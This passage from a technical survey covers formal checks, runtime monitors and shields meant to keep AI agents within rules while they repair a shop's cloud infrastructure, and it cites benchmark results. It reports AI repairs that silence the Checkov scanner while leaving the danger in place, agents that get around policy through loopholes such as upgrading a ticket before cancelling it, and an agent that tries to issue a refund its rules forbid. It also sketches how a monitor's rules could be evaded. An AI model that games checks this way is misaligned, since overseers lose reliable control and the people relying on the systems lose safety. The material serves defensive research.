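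Comparing the network before and after a change avoids part of this difficulty. *Network Analysis with Parametric NetKAT* (2026) describes a Batfish query that takes two versions of a network and returns the differences in what packets can reach. As with Amazon's comparison of old and new access policies, nobody has to write a full specification. The shop's gate could hold back any repair that opens a path from the internet, whatever the agent was trying to do. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) scores repairs written by language models in a similar way, using Batfish to compare the repaired network's behavior with that of a correct reference version. In a real outage there is no reference version, and the old configuration may itself be faulty.

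### When the model of a device is wrong

Batfish analyzes a model of each router, so it can miss a fault or report one that doesn't exist if the real router behaves differently. Brown and colleagues found that most of these errors came from behavior that the manufacturers had never documented. Small differences between versions of the router software, which people often blame, rarely caused trouble. For example, a configuration may filter incoming routes with a policy that nobody has defined. The router could then accept every route or reject every route, and the manual doesn't specify which. If Batfish assumes the wrong behavior, its answer could be wrong even if the rest of its analysis is correct.

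The developers at first fixed these errors as they came up, but by 2019 they were looking for them systematically. They built small networks from the manufacturers' real software, configured them in unusual ways, and compared the results with Batfish's predictions. They also wrote a second engine that traces individual packets and checked that it agreed with the main one. This exposed mistakes in how Batfish handled several complex features of production networks, including some forms of address translation, the feature that hid the internet traffic in the shop's example. Brown and colleagues say that the tests have greatly reduced errors but don't guarantee that the model matches reality, and that serious mistakes can still be found with a faulty model because many checks don't depend on the part that is wrong. That is reassuring if the goal is to find more bugs, but less so if a gate is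 supposed to be sound, because one wrong assumption may be enough to let a violation through.

Running the real software avoids the modeling problem. Microsoft Research's *Tech Showcase* describes a prototype that runs each device's own software in a virtual machine, connects the machines as they are in production, and loads the real configurations. Engineers can then extract the routing information and analyze it with a solver. Brown and colleagues chose a model because emulation doesn't scale as well. The shop can't run its cloud provider's internal network software, but it could set up a few servers in a test account and check whether connections succeed or fail as the model predicts.

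### Pattern rules for infrastructure as code

The usual checks on infrastructure as code are much simpler. Checkov compares Terraform files with a library of security rules and reports a pass or failure for each rule. Open Policy Agent (OPA) lets companies write their own rules in Rego and run them on a Terraform plan. Sentinel is a similar tool for HashiCorp's own products. When a change fails a Sentinel rule, Sentinel can issue a warning, block the change unless an authorized person overrides the block, or block it with no override.

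Rules like these run a fixed test on one configuration, which is enough for a simple setting. If every disk must have encryption switched on, the scanner reads that setting, and a solver would add nothing. R1 is different because it concerns every connection that anyone on the internet might try. A common pattern rule rejects any firewall rule open to 0.0.0.0/0, the notation for all addresses. The agent's first proposal would pass, although it admits millions of strangers, and so would a pair of firewall rules that each admit half the internet. A more careful author could catch both by comparing address ranges in Rego, but a solver searches the possible connections themselves, so nobody has to foresee such cases.

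Even a short pattern rule can have gaps. *ARPACCINO* (Romeo, Arena and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that writes Rego rules. When asked to allow only virtual machines with four cores, the agent wrote a rule that rejects any machine in the plan's top-level module with a different number. But Terraform lists machines from nested modules in another part of the plan, so the rule never checks them. The rule also doesn't reject a machine if the plan omits its core count, because the comparison then has no result. OPA's built-in checker tests only a rule's syntax, so Romeo and colleagues had a human expert approve each rule before use.

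Tool names can obscure the difference between a pattern rule and a proof. For example, *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) includes a component called the "Security Prover", which runs OPA rules and scanners such as Checkov.

### How often agents' changes pass

*IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) tested how well language models repair faulty infrastructure files. The 70 files came from Checkov's own test suite, and each broke a different Checkov rule. Fifty were for Terraform and 20 for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. Three models each tried to repair every file using three methods, for a total of 630 runs. The plain prompt contained the file and a general request to fix the security problem. The detailed prompt also named the broken rule and the affected resource, and required an answer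 in a fixed format. The third method started with the detailed prompt and, if the repair failed, gave the model Checkov's findings and up to two more attempts.

A repair passed if Checkov could parse the file, no longer reported the original problem, and reported no new ones. These are the results for the Terraform files:

| Model | Plain prompt | Detailed prompt | With Checkov's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
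| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

Every Terraform repair was syntactically valid, including the many that fixed nothing. In one case, the file described a server with an unencrypted disk, and Sonnet removed the server's public address. This looked like a security improvement but left the disk unencrypted. Sonnet fixed the problem on its second attempt, once it had Checkov's findings.

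Feedback helped most with the faults closest to R1, which were in six Terraform files that exposed something to the public. The three models together passed 17% of their attempts at these files with the plain prompt and 94% with Checkov's findings. Six files is a small sample, and the gap partly reflects missing information, because the plain prompt did not specify which fault to fix. The 20 Kubernetes files were easier. Both Claude models repaired all of them with every method, and Llama's success rate rose from 45% with the plain prompt to 100% with feedback.

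Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, had models write new Terraform code for 186 tasks described in English. Terraform checked the code against the cloud provider's schema and then tried to produce a plan, which OPA tested against a Rego rule written for that task. GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the study, passed all three checks at the first attempt on 62.4% of the tasks. A small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, passed on 14.0%, and 144 of its 160 failures came at the schema check, often because it had used settings that don't exist. GPT-5.4 failed 70 tasks, 28 at the schema check and 28 at the policy check. Better models are likely to make fewer schema mistakes, so a company's own rules will probably account for a larger share of the failures.

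Jouini examined the policy failures of an older model, GPT-4o. With access to documentation and up to three retries, GPT-4o passed 84.4% of the tasks, and 14 of its failures were at the policy stage. When Jouini added the text of the rules to the prompt, 11 of the 14 passed. Those rules typically required an arbitrary name that the task did not mention, such as "example" for a storage bucket. The other three failed because of errors in the benchmark, where two rules contradicted themselves and one query looked for a value in the wrong place. So none of the 14 failures shows that the model could not follow a correct rule it could read.

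This is a good reason for the shop to show the agent the rules and to report the exact violation to it when the gate blocks a change. The engineers should also test their rules on changes they know are good. Otherwise they may not discover that a rule contradicts itself until it blocks an urgent repair.

Khan and colleagues also found that feedback from real tools improves results. Their system, in which several agents write and check Terraform code together, raised GPT-5's score on an earlier version of the same benchmark from 54.9 to 74.0. Without feedback from trial deployments, the score was only 56.9.

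### Does passing a scanner mean that a change is safe?

Chauhan's experiment used the same checker, Checkov, to give the models feedback and to grade the result. A score of 92% therefore means that Checkov stopped reporting problems in 92% of the files. If a file described several resources, including an unencrypted database, a model could pass all three tests by removing the database from the file. Terraform would then plan to delete the real database. Chauhan measured the size of each repair but did not count large edits as failures, and there is no sign that the models did anything this drastic. Still, an agent that keeps trying until its change passes a scan will sometimes find one that passes but defeats the purpose of the rule.

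*TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) looked for AI repairs that satisfy the scanner Checkov without removing the danger. Three models each attempted the same 96 repairs, and the main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, cleared the Checkov finding it was asked to fix in 83.3% of them. Only 10.4% of the repaired files passed every Checkov rule, but this is weak evidence about the quality of the repairs because the prompt had asked for a minimal fix to one problem. More worryingly, people who examined 14 repairs to real-world code by hand judged that ten had silenced the scanner but left the danger in place, for example by moving an unrestricted permission to a part of the file that the rule didn't cover.

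This evidence is weak because nine of the ten cases involve the same Checkov rule. When the researchers added supporting files so that Terraform could produce plans for more of the real-world code, reviewers examined 31 repairs and found no such case. The study shows how a repair could pass a scan without fixing the problem, but gives no reliable estimate of how often this happens. Alsaid and colleagues recommend comparing the permissions in effect before and after a repair, with a tool such as AWS's Access Analyzer. Moving an unrestricted permission around the file would not change what it allows, so an exact comparison would show that the repair had removed nothing.

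### What a plan leaves out

A Terraform plan can't contain values that the cloud provider chooses later. When the shop's agent proposes a new server, for instance, the plan marks its address as known only after Terraform applies the change. A pattern rule may handle a missing value wrongly. If the rule requires a particular value, the missing value fails the check, and Jouini had to correct false failures of this kind in the benchmark. If the rule forbids particular values, the missing value passes.

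A solver can treat the missing value as an unknown. Suppose the agent plans a new server with address *x* and a firewall rule that lets it connect to the database. If the checker knows nothing about *x*, the solver will choose an address on the internet and report a violation of R1. But the plan does say which part of the network the server will be in, and that fixes a range:

10.0.3.0 ≤ x ≤ 10.0.3.255

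With this condition added, no violation remains, whichever address the provider picks. The proof assumes that the provider assigns an address from the right range, which is much safer than guessing the address itself.

Other gaps are harder to fill. Terraform previews changes only to the resources it manages. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, explain that Terraform has no record of resources created through the provider's website or command line. Engineers at a major cloud provider told them that people often work this way during incidents because it is faster. If a developer set up a database by hand last week, a check of R1 based on Terraform's records will leave it out. The provider doesn't keep a single list of all resources either, so a checker has to query many services to build a complete record. The plan may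 also fail partway for reasons it doesn't show. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) gives the example of a server that refers to an outdated machine image. The code passes the syntax checks but fails when Terraform tries to create the server.

A check of the final state also ignores how the system gets there. When Terraform has to replace a server, it normally deletes the old one before creating the new one. A plan that replaces all three of the shop's replicas ends with three healthy replicas, as R3 requires, but there may be none for a few minutes. R2 also depends on the past. The plan shows that the agent proposes to delete a production database, but not whether anyone has verified a backup in the last 24 hours.

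## How can a monitor judge an action by what happened before it?

R2 may allow a request to delete the shop's production database an hour after someone verified a backup but forbid the identical request two days later. To tell these cases apart, a gate needs a runtime monitor that stores the facts its rules will need later.

Rules about earlier events catch a good share of real mistakes. *LEANGUARD* (2026) replayed the runs of customer-service agents that had no guardrail. In those runs, 33 rule-breaking calls had gone through and changed something, and 17 of them broke a rule about earlier events.

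### Past-time temporal logic

Temporal logic is ordinary logic with extra operators for time. The past-time version only looks backwards, which suits a gate because the gate has to decide before the action happens. Two operators are enough for R2:

- ◆φ ("once φ") is true now if φ is true now or was true at some earlier point.
- φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") is true now if ψ was true at some point and φ has been true at every later point, up to and including now.

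A monitor doesn't have to search the whole trace to evaluate these. With a subscript *i* for the value at the *i*-th event:

(◆φ)ᵢ = φᵢ ∨ (◆φ)ᵢ₋₁

(φ S ψ)ᵢ = ψᵢ ∨ (φᵢ ∧ (φ S ψ)ᵢ₋₁)

Each value depends only on the current event and the previous value, which is false before the trace begins. The monitor therefore stores one bit per operator, however long the trace gets.

*Metric first-order temporal logic* (MFOTL) can distinguish one database from another, or yesterday from last month, which a single bit can't. "First-order" means that formulas may contain variables, such as *d* for a database, with ∀d for "for every d" and ∃b for "there is a b". "Metric" means that an operator may have a time window. For example, ◆[0,24] φ is true if φ was true at some point in the last 24 hours.

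Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* that ordinary code with some stored state could make the same checks. They prefer MFOTL because a rule's meaning then doesn't depend on the program that checks it, so different programs can check the same rule. They used MonPoly, an existing MFOTL monitor, and compared it with a version whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof and with DejaVu, an independently written monitor. All three flagged the same 347 of 483 recorded attacks.

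MFOTL can't express every rule that needs memory. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* that it can't in general handle containment when things can be nested to any depth and the nesting changes during the run. A rule about every database in a project and its nested subprojects might run into this problem.

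### R2 step by step

Let verified(b, d) record that backup *b* of production database *d* passed a check, and let delete(d) be a request to delete *d*. With □ for "at every point in the trace" and → for "implies", R2 becomes:

□ ∀d. delete(d) → ◆[0,24] ∃b. verified(b, d)

For each database, the monitor stores the time of the most recent successful check. It can discard earlier ones, because if any check falls within the last 24 hours, the most recent one does too. When the agent asks to delete *d*, the monitor allows the deletion only if it has a stored time for *d* and that time is at most 24 hours ago.

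Suppose the shop has moved its customer records into a second production database, separate from its orders. The agent is moving both databases to new servers and wants to delete the old copies. Hours count from midnight on Monday, and the two middle columns show the times the monitor has stored after each event:

| Hour | Event | Orders | Customers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Backup b1 of orders passes its check | 0 | – | |
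| 5 | Backup c1 of customers passes its check | 0 | 5 | |
| 20 | Agent asks to delete customers | 0 | 5 | Allow (15 hours) |
| 27 | Agent asks to delete orders | 0 | 5 | Block (27 hours) |
| 28 | Backup b2 of orders fails its check | 0 | 5 | |
| 29 | Backup b2 passes a second check | 29 | 5 | |
| 30 | Agent asks to delete orders | 29 | 5 | Allow (1 hour) |

At hour 27, someone had verified a backup in the previous 24 hours, but of the customer database. A rule without variables would have allowed the agent to delete the orders. The failed check at hour 28 changes nothing, because only a successful check counts as verified(b, d).

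The subtraction gives the number that the Cedar version of R2 had to receive from another program, `hoursSinceVerifiedBackup`. A monitor could be that program.

Now suppose that the agent runs short of disk space after hour 29:

| Hour | Event | Verdict of the first formula |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | Backup b2 of orders passes its check | |
| 30 | Agent deletes backup b2 | |
| 31 | Agent asks to delete orders | Allow (2 hours) |

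The monitor allows the deletion, and the shop could lose its orders for good. The formula is a faithful translation of R2, which requires only that a backup was verified and not that it still exists. The engineers have to change the rule itself. Let removed(b, d) record that someone deleted backup *b* of database *d*:

□ ∀d. delete(d) → ∃b. (¬removed(b, d) S[0,24] verified(b, d))

This requires a particular backup that passed a check in the last 24 hours and that nobody has removed since. The monitor now has to store a list of each database's backups and when each last passed a check, and cross a backup off when someone removes it. At hour 30 it crosses off b2. The only backup left, b1, passed its check 31 hours before the request, so the monitor blocks the deletion at hour 31.

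The position of ∃b matters. Suppose an engineer wrote this condition instead:

(¬∃b. removed(b, d)) S[0,24] (∃b. verified(b, d))

This requires that nobody has removed any backup of the database since the last check. If the agent verified backup b2 and then removed the outdated b1, the monitor would block the deletion of the database even though b2 was intact.

"Since" also covers the present moment, which helps in cases like PocketOS, where a single call apparently removed both the data and the backups. If the monitor records such a call as delete(d) and removed(b, d) at the same point, the second formula blocks it. This works only if whoever connects the monitor to the provider's API knows that deleting the volume deletes the backups too. The formula also doesn't stop the agent from deleting b2 an hour after the database is gone, so the shop would need another rule to protect the backups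 of deleted databases.

### Designs for AI agents

AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun introduced in 2025, often serves as the baseline in tests of newer systems. An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, conditions, and an action to take if the conditions hold. For R2, the trigger would be a request to delete a database, the condition would be that no recent check is on record, and the action would be to stop the agent. Researchers disagree about how well AgentSpec handles history. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups it with monitors that lack the memory to enforce rules about earlier events, while Kekatos and colleagues credit it with a formal semantics and some rules that take history into account.

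*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks a tool call while the model is still writing it. Its rule language includes words such as "before" and "after". Agent-C translates the rules into formulas, and an SMT solver decides whether adding the new call to the trace would break a rule. If so, Agent-C makes the model try again and penalizes repeating the same mistake. With an open-weight model, it can go back a few tokens and regenerate a single argument. Commercial providers don't reveal all the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C regenerates the whole call.

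An Agent-C rule can also query the current state of the system. In one test, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account for an order paid by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply even though its instructions forbade this. Agent-C compared the requested payment method with the one on record and blocked the refund. For R2, the shop could query the cloud provider to check whether b2 still exists. This would detect if an engineer had deleted the backup by hand, which the trace might not show.

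Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests for a shop and an airline. Without a guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules 77.4% of the time and GPT-5 83.7%. With Agent-C, both reached 100%, and task success rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Open-weight models followed the rules an average of 37.8% of the time without a guardrail, 82.3% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C.

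For each decision, VIGIL makes one solver query over the trace recorded so far. It first turns the raw tool calls into events that show which files and values passed from one step to the next, then fills in the rule's variables with objects from the run. Because the recorded trace is finite, "once" becomes a finite list of alternatives. At hour 30 in the first table above, for instance, ◆[0,24] would become "the check at hour 0 is recent enough, or the check at hour 29 is". If the recorded events contradict the rule, the solver returns the conflicting facts, which VIGIL uses to identify and block the offending call.

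Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 labeled runs and report that it detected 95.8% of the violations. About one alarm in ten was false. The solver's answers are exact, so the errors presumably arise when VIGIL translates the run into events or the written rule into a formula. VIGIL also can't detect what happens inside a script that the agent calls. In another 216 runs, agents used packaged instructions and tools from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks. VIGIL correctly flagged 34 of these runs, or about 16%, for breaking a stated rule.

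### Verifying the whole plan first

A monitor that blocks a call may leave a repair half finished. To avoid this, the Soteria system described in *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent submit a plan for the whole task in a small programming language. The plan may branch depending on what a tool returns. In the shop's case, it might check a backup, delete the old database if the check passes, and stop otherwise.

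The Dafny verifier, which Amazon used for its authorization engine, then examines every path through the plan. It keeps an imaginary log of the calls on each path and tests whether the log would satisfy every rule. If the plan deleted the database on both branches, Dafny would find a path on which a deletion follows a failed check, and the agent would have to revise the plan before calling any tool. Dafny also checks whether the plan could get stuck. Because it checks the entire plan, it can also require a later step, such as revoking a permission.

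Soteria orders events by their position in the trace rather than by clock time, so to apply an airline rule that allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, the agent has to call a tool that calculates the booking's age. Soteria also rejects plans that contain cycles, so an agent couldn't submit "restart the replica and repeat until it is healthy" as a loop.

Some plans fail verification even after several attempts, and an agent may stray from a plan that passed. Soteria therefore also runs a monitor that checks each call against the recorded trace and blocks violations. The agent can then use the plan to see what it could do instead.

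He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, which involve longer sequences of tool calls. There were no violations with Soteria on any of them. These are the airline results, where success means that the agent completed the task without breaking a rule:

| Model | No guardrail | AgentSpec | Soteria |
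|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% success, 29 violations | 50%, 8 | 60%, 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28%, 25 | 36%, 14 | 62%, 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30%, 28 | 26%, 21 | 70%, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52%, 11 | 56%, 7 | 88%, 0 |

Most of Soteria's reduction in violations came from the monitor. When He and colleagues added the system's parts one at a time, verifying the plan reduced violations only from 13 to 10 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 for Gemini. Adding ready-made plans for standard procedures made little difference. Violations fell to zero only when they added the monitor.

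Planning seems to help mainly with task success. On the retail tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 90.4% of the time with Soteria and 46.5% without a guardrail. The unguarded model often gathered the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human instead of making the change. The advantage is less certain for weaker models. In five repeated runs on the airline tasks with fewer planning attempts, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50.8% with Soteria and 48.0% with AgentSpec, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

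Without a guardrail, Opus completed 30.2% of the Toolathlon tasks, but only 11.6% while obeying every rule. With Soteria, it completed 18.6%. Soteria therefore increased the number of tasks completed within the rules but reduced the number completed overall.

### How much delay the checks add

Soteria's planning is much slower than its monitoring. On the airline tasks, planning took a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per turn of the conversation, depending on the model, and up to about eight seconds in the slowest 1% of turns. The monitor doesn't use a solver and adds almost no time. With GPT-5.4-mini, the median step was faster with the monitor, at about 1 second instead of 2.5, because the agent spent less time recovering from bad calls. Planning also costs money. An airline task with Opus cost $0.80 on average with Soteria, compared with $0.32 without a guardrail, but on Toolathlon, where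 one plan covers the whole task, Soteria more than halved the cost.

Agent-C and VIGIL use a solver for each decision. Their formulas cover the recorded trace, so the formulas grow as the run continues, although Agent-C saves time by reusing earlier solver work. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) avoids the solver by translating each rule in advance into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them as events occur. The paper reports that this takes orders of magnitude less time per call than the methods it was compared with, such as language models acting as judges.

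For the shop's agent, even a few seconds of planning would be a small part of a repair that involves restarting servers and moving databases.

### What "100% conformance" measures

He and colleagues count a run as conforming if it breaks none of the formulas that Soteria's monitor enforces, so a monitor whose code works will score 100% almost by definition. The same applies to Agent-C's perfect score, because Kamath and colleagues define compliance as satisfying the specification that Agent-C enforces. Such a score is good evidence that the monitor enforces its rules, but it can't reveal a missing or badly written rule. He and colleagues spent a few hours on the formulas for each benchmark, then corrected some and added others while auditing the results, so the first set evidently had gaps.

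An example from the Soteria paper shows how a gap in the rules could remain. An unguarded agent, asked to cancel two airline reservations, upgraded one of them to business class because the policy allows business-class cancellations, and then cancelled it. The benchmark gave it full marks. The paper calls the upgrade a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, but neither of Soteria's two formulas for cancellations would stop it. They accept any business-class reservation if the agent has looked it up and confirmed that none of its flights have been flown. An agent could upgrade the ticket, then make both checks and cancel it without breaking either formula.

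The shop's R2 has a similar loophole, even in the version with "since". An agent could empty the orders database, back up the empty version, verify that backup, and then delete the database.

The task success rates are more informative because the benchmarks' own graders decide whether the agent completed the task. The baselines' violation counts are also useful, but He and colleagues had to translate their formulas into AgentSpec's format, and some of AgentSpec's violations may result from that translation.

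### How often monitors stop harmless runs

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a test system called ShiftGuard, cites a false-alarm rate of 29.3% for formal monitors. This matches a result of Kekatos and colleagues, whose rules flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is 22.0% to 37.8%.

The 29.3% has more to do with the recordings than with formal monitors. Kekatos and colleagues took runs of GPT-4o from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the text an agent reads, and replayed them through five general rules. Each rule required an approval at some point before a risky action, such as a payment or a deletion. But the user in AgentDojo sends one message at the start and never replies to the agent's proposals, so the trace never contains an approval. The condition "once approved"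 is therefore always false, and the rules flag every risky action. They flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 79.2% of the harmless banking runs, because a banking agent's job is to make payments.

The rules would probably stop fewer harmless runs if the users could reply to the agent. In τ-bench, a simulated user keeps talking to the agent, and 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contained explicit permission before the agent changed anything.

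Kekatos and colleagues also reduced false alarms by replacing the general payment rule with a more specific one, which flags only payments to recipients with no earlier record in the account data. The false alarm rate on banking runs fell from 44.0% to 24.0%, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. An attacker who could plant one line in the recorded data could make most of the flagged payments pass, unless the monitor accepted only answers to lookups that the agent had actually made.

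R2 could fail in the same way as the approval rules. If the shop's backup tool didn't report its checks to the monitor, the monitor would block every deletion of a production database. The monitor would still be sound, but far from transparent.

VIGIL's false-positive rate was below 10% on Li and colleagues' labeled runs. The causes of unwanted blocks vary widely in other systems. *LEANGUARD* stopped 15,291 calls in harmless runs of one benchmark, but 61.7% of them lacked authority or approval, as expected when the agent may only read data. On τ²-bench, its rules about earlier events stopped 411 calls, 164 of them only because the rules were stricter than the benchmark's own policy. *Tether* (2026) watches a coding agent's system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. If the agent searches a whole folder with a tool such as grep, the tool may open a forbidden file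 that the agent wasn't looking for, and the monitor can't distinguish this from an intentional read.

### Tests on infrastructure

Few of these tests resemble the shop's situation. The agents in τ-bench and τ²-bench serve retail and airline customers, while those in AgentDojo handle banking, messages, travel and office work. Soteria's rules for Toolathlon include a ban on deletions in production, but He and colleagues chose tasks that involve the terminal, files and documents, so the ban may never have applied. VIGIL's runs include some operational tasks. Kekatos and colleagues checked rules with a 24-hour window like R2's, but on short logs they wrote themselves, because none of the attack recordings they examined contained real timestamps.

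ShiftGuard covers sixteen infrastructure operations, such as restarting jobs, deleting stored files and granting roles. It tests whether conditions still hold when a change takes effect, but it doesn't test rules about earlier events.

The closest match to R2 is in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), where an incident-response agent needs a recent approval before making a destructive repair. The monitor blocked the repair when the approval was missing or out of date, and allowed it when the approval was valid. The test used four runs with a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and the repairs were only entries in a program's memory.

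## How does a shield prevent actions that are safe now but lead to trouble?

Suppose one of the shop's three replicas has crashed and the agent wants to drain another (take it out of service) to apply a fix. R3 requires at least one healthy replica, and one would remain, so a monitor reports no violation. Then the last replica crashes and the website goes down. The mistake was to drain a replica when one more crash could take the website down, and a gate can catch that only by checking what could happen after the drain.

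A shield uses a model of the system to prevent actions that are safe now but lead to trouble later. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues developed the method in *Shield Synthesis* (2015) for hardware that is too complicated to verify. One of their examples is a traffic light controller that must never show green to both roads. The lights must always show something, so the shield can't halt the controller or wait to see what it does next, and has to correct a wrong output immediately. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted the method to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and would otherwise have to make dangerous mistakes to learn from them.

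### Solving a game against the environment

Computing a shield requires a finite model of the system and a safety property. The model lists the system's possible states, the actions available to the agent, and how the environment might respond. For a rule about earlier events, such as R2, the state also includes the monitor's memory.

The algorithm treats the model as a game in which the agent chooses an action, the environment makes a move, and the agent loses if the system ever reaches a state that breaks the rule. A strategy that wins against the worst possible moves also works when the environment's moves, such as crashes, happen by chance.

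Write δ(s, a, e) for the state that follows when the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and the environment makes move *e*. The algorithm starts with every state that obeys the rule and repeatedly removes those from which the environment could force a loss:

W₀ = all states that obey the rule

Wᵢ₊₁ = all states s in Wᵢ with some action a such that δ(s, a, e) is in Wᵢ for every move e

The computation stops when a round removes no states. The remaining states form the safe set W, also called the winning region. In each state of W, the shield allows exactly the actions that keep the system in W, whatever the environment does. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) notes that the computation takes time proportional to the size of the game. It runs once, in advance, so at runtime the shield only has to look up the current state.

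### R3 step by step

For R3, the state is the number of healthy replicas, from 0 to 3. In each turn the agent may drain one replica, wait, or restore one, and then the environment may break one. Only state 0 violates R3, so W₀ = {1, 2, 3}. The table gives the possible numbers of healthy replicas at the end of the turn, without and with a failure:

| Healthy now | Drain one | Wait | Restore one |
|---|---|---|---|
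| 3 | 2 or 1: allow | 3 or 2: allow | 3 or 2: allow |
| 2 | 1 or 0: forbid | 2 or 1: allow | 3 or 2: allow |
| 1 | 0: forbid | 1 or 0: forbid | 2 or 1: allow |

Every state in W₀ has at least one action that avoids state 0, so the first round removes nothing and the safe set is {1, 2, 3}.

The shield forbids draining when two replicas are healthy, because the one left running could fail before the agent's next turn. A monitor that checks only the state right after the agent's action would allow it, because one replica is still running at that point.

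When only one replica is healthy, the only safe action is to restore another. If the agent asks to drain the healthy replica and the gate only blocks the request, the effect is the same as waiting, and the next failure takes the website down. The shield has to restore a replica instead. It also has to act if the agent proposes nothing, for example because the agent is still reading logs.

This model assumes that a restored replica is working before the next failure can happen. If a restart instead takes the whole turn, the environment can break the only healthy replica while another is still starting. No action is then safe in state 1, so the first round removes it. The second round removes nothing, because with two healthy replicas the agent can start restoring the third, and even after a failure there will be two again. The safe set is now {2, 3}. The shield now forbids draining even when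 all three replicas are healthy, because a failure after the drain could leave only one.

In other systems the danger may be many steps away. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-liter water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to two liters flow in per second while the valve is open, and once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds, so opening it can add six liters before it can be closed. Their shield therefore blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, even though the tank isn't full yet.

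### What the proof guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way never allows a violation and always leaves the agent at least one permitted action, as long as the real system does only what the model allows. If the system does anything else, the guarantee no longer holds. The construction counts that case as a win for the shield, because no strategy could be expected to prepare for behavior that the model rules out.

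The shield also provably interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if some environment that fits both the model and the events so far could cause a violation afterward, whatever the agent did next. But the shield isn't transparent, because ruling out every possible violation means refusing some actions that would have turned out fine. For example, it would forbid the agent from draining a replica while two are healthy, even if nothing would have broken and R3 would have held throughout.

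### Choosing the action before or after the agent

A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a *post-shield* checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. Both enforce the same rule, but a post-shield also requires someone to decide in advance what the replacement should be. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, leave this decision to the user and suggest a fixed harmless action, the least risky action, or the safe action that the agent rates most highly. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one.

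A post-shield works with an agent that was trained without it, as commercial language models usually are. However, the agent can perform worse than one trained with the shield, as happened in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023).

Replacing one action may not be enough if the agent's later actions depend on the original having been carried out. Bloem and colleagues let their shield depart from the controller's output for up to *k* steps after an error. If the controller errs again during this recovery, the shield switches to a fail-safe mode that still enforces the rules but no longer tries to stay close to the controller's output.

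### Shields that accept some risk

The game treats a freak accident like an everyday event. A *probabilistic shield* instead uses estimated probabilities and forbids an action only if its risk exceeds a chosen limit. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state s′, and let m(s′) be the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can achieve from s′ onwards. Then:

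risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′), summed over all s′

The calculation usually covers a limited number of steps, because even a very unlikely failure will happen eventually if the system runs forever.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each turn that one of the shop's replicas breaks, and the engineers set the risk limit at 2%. With one healthy replica, waiting has a 1% risk, because the agent could restore a replica in the next turn and be safe from then on, so the shield allows it. If the agent chooses to wait again in the next turn, the shield will allow that for the same reason. If the agent waits for 20 turns, the probability that the website goes down is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

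Koenighofer and colleagues acknowledge that a shielded agent can exceed the overall limit in this way. A shield could track the risks the agent has already taken, but such shields are harder to compute and may refuse an action because of an earlier risk that caused no harm. If no action meets the limit, Pranger and Könighofer's shield permits the least risky one, so it can't guarantee the limit in that state.

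### Numbers and text

A rule may also involve disk space, elapsed time or the text of a command, which, unlike the number of replicas, can take too many values to list. One solution is to divide the values into a limited number of ranges. The shield can still be sound if it assumes the worst case in each range, although wide ranges will make it refuse more actions than necessary. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* computes strategies from sample points and describes some of them as "statistically safe", which is a weaker guarantee than a proof.

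Another approach, which Koenighofer and colleagues mention in their survey, avoids choosing ranges by hand by building shields from temporal formulas that contain statements about numbers and other data. A guarantee over all possible values then depends on the solver finishing a harder calculation than for a finite game.

### Learning a shield from an agent's logs

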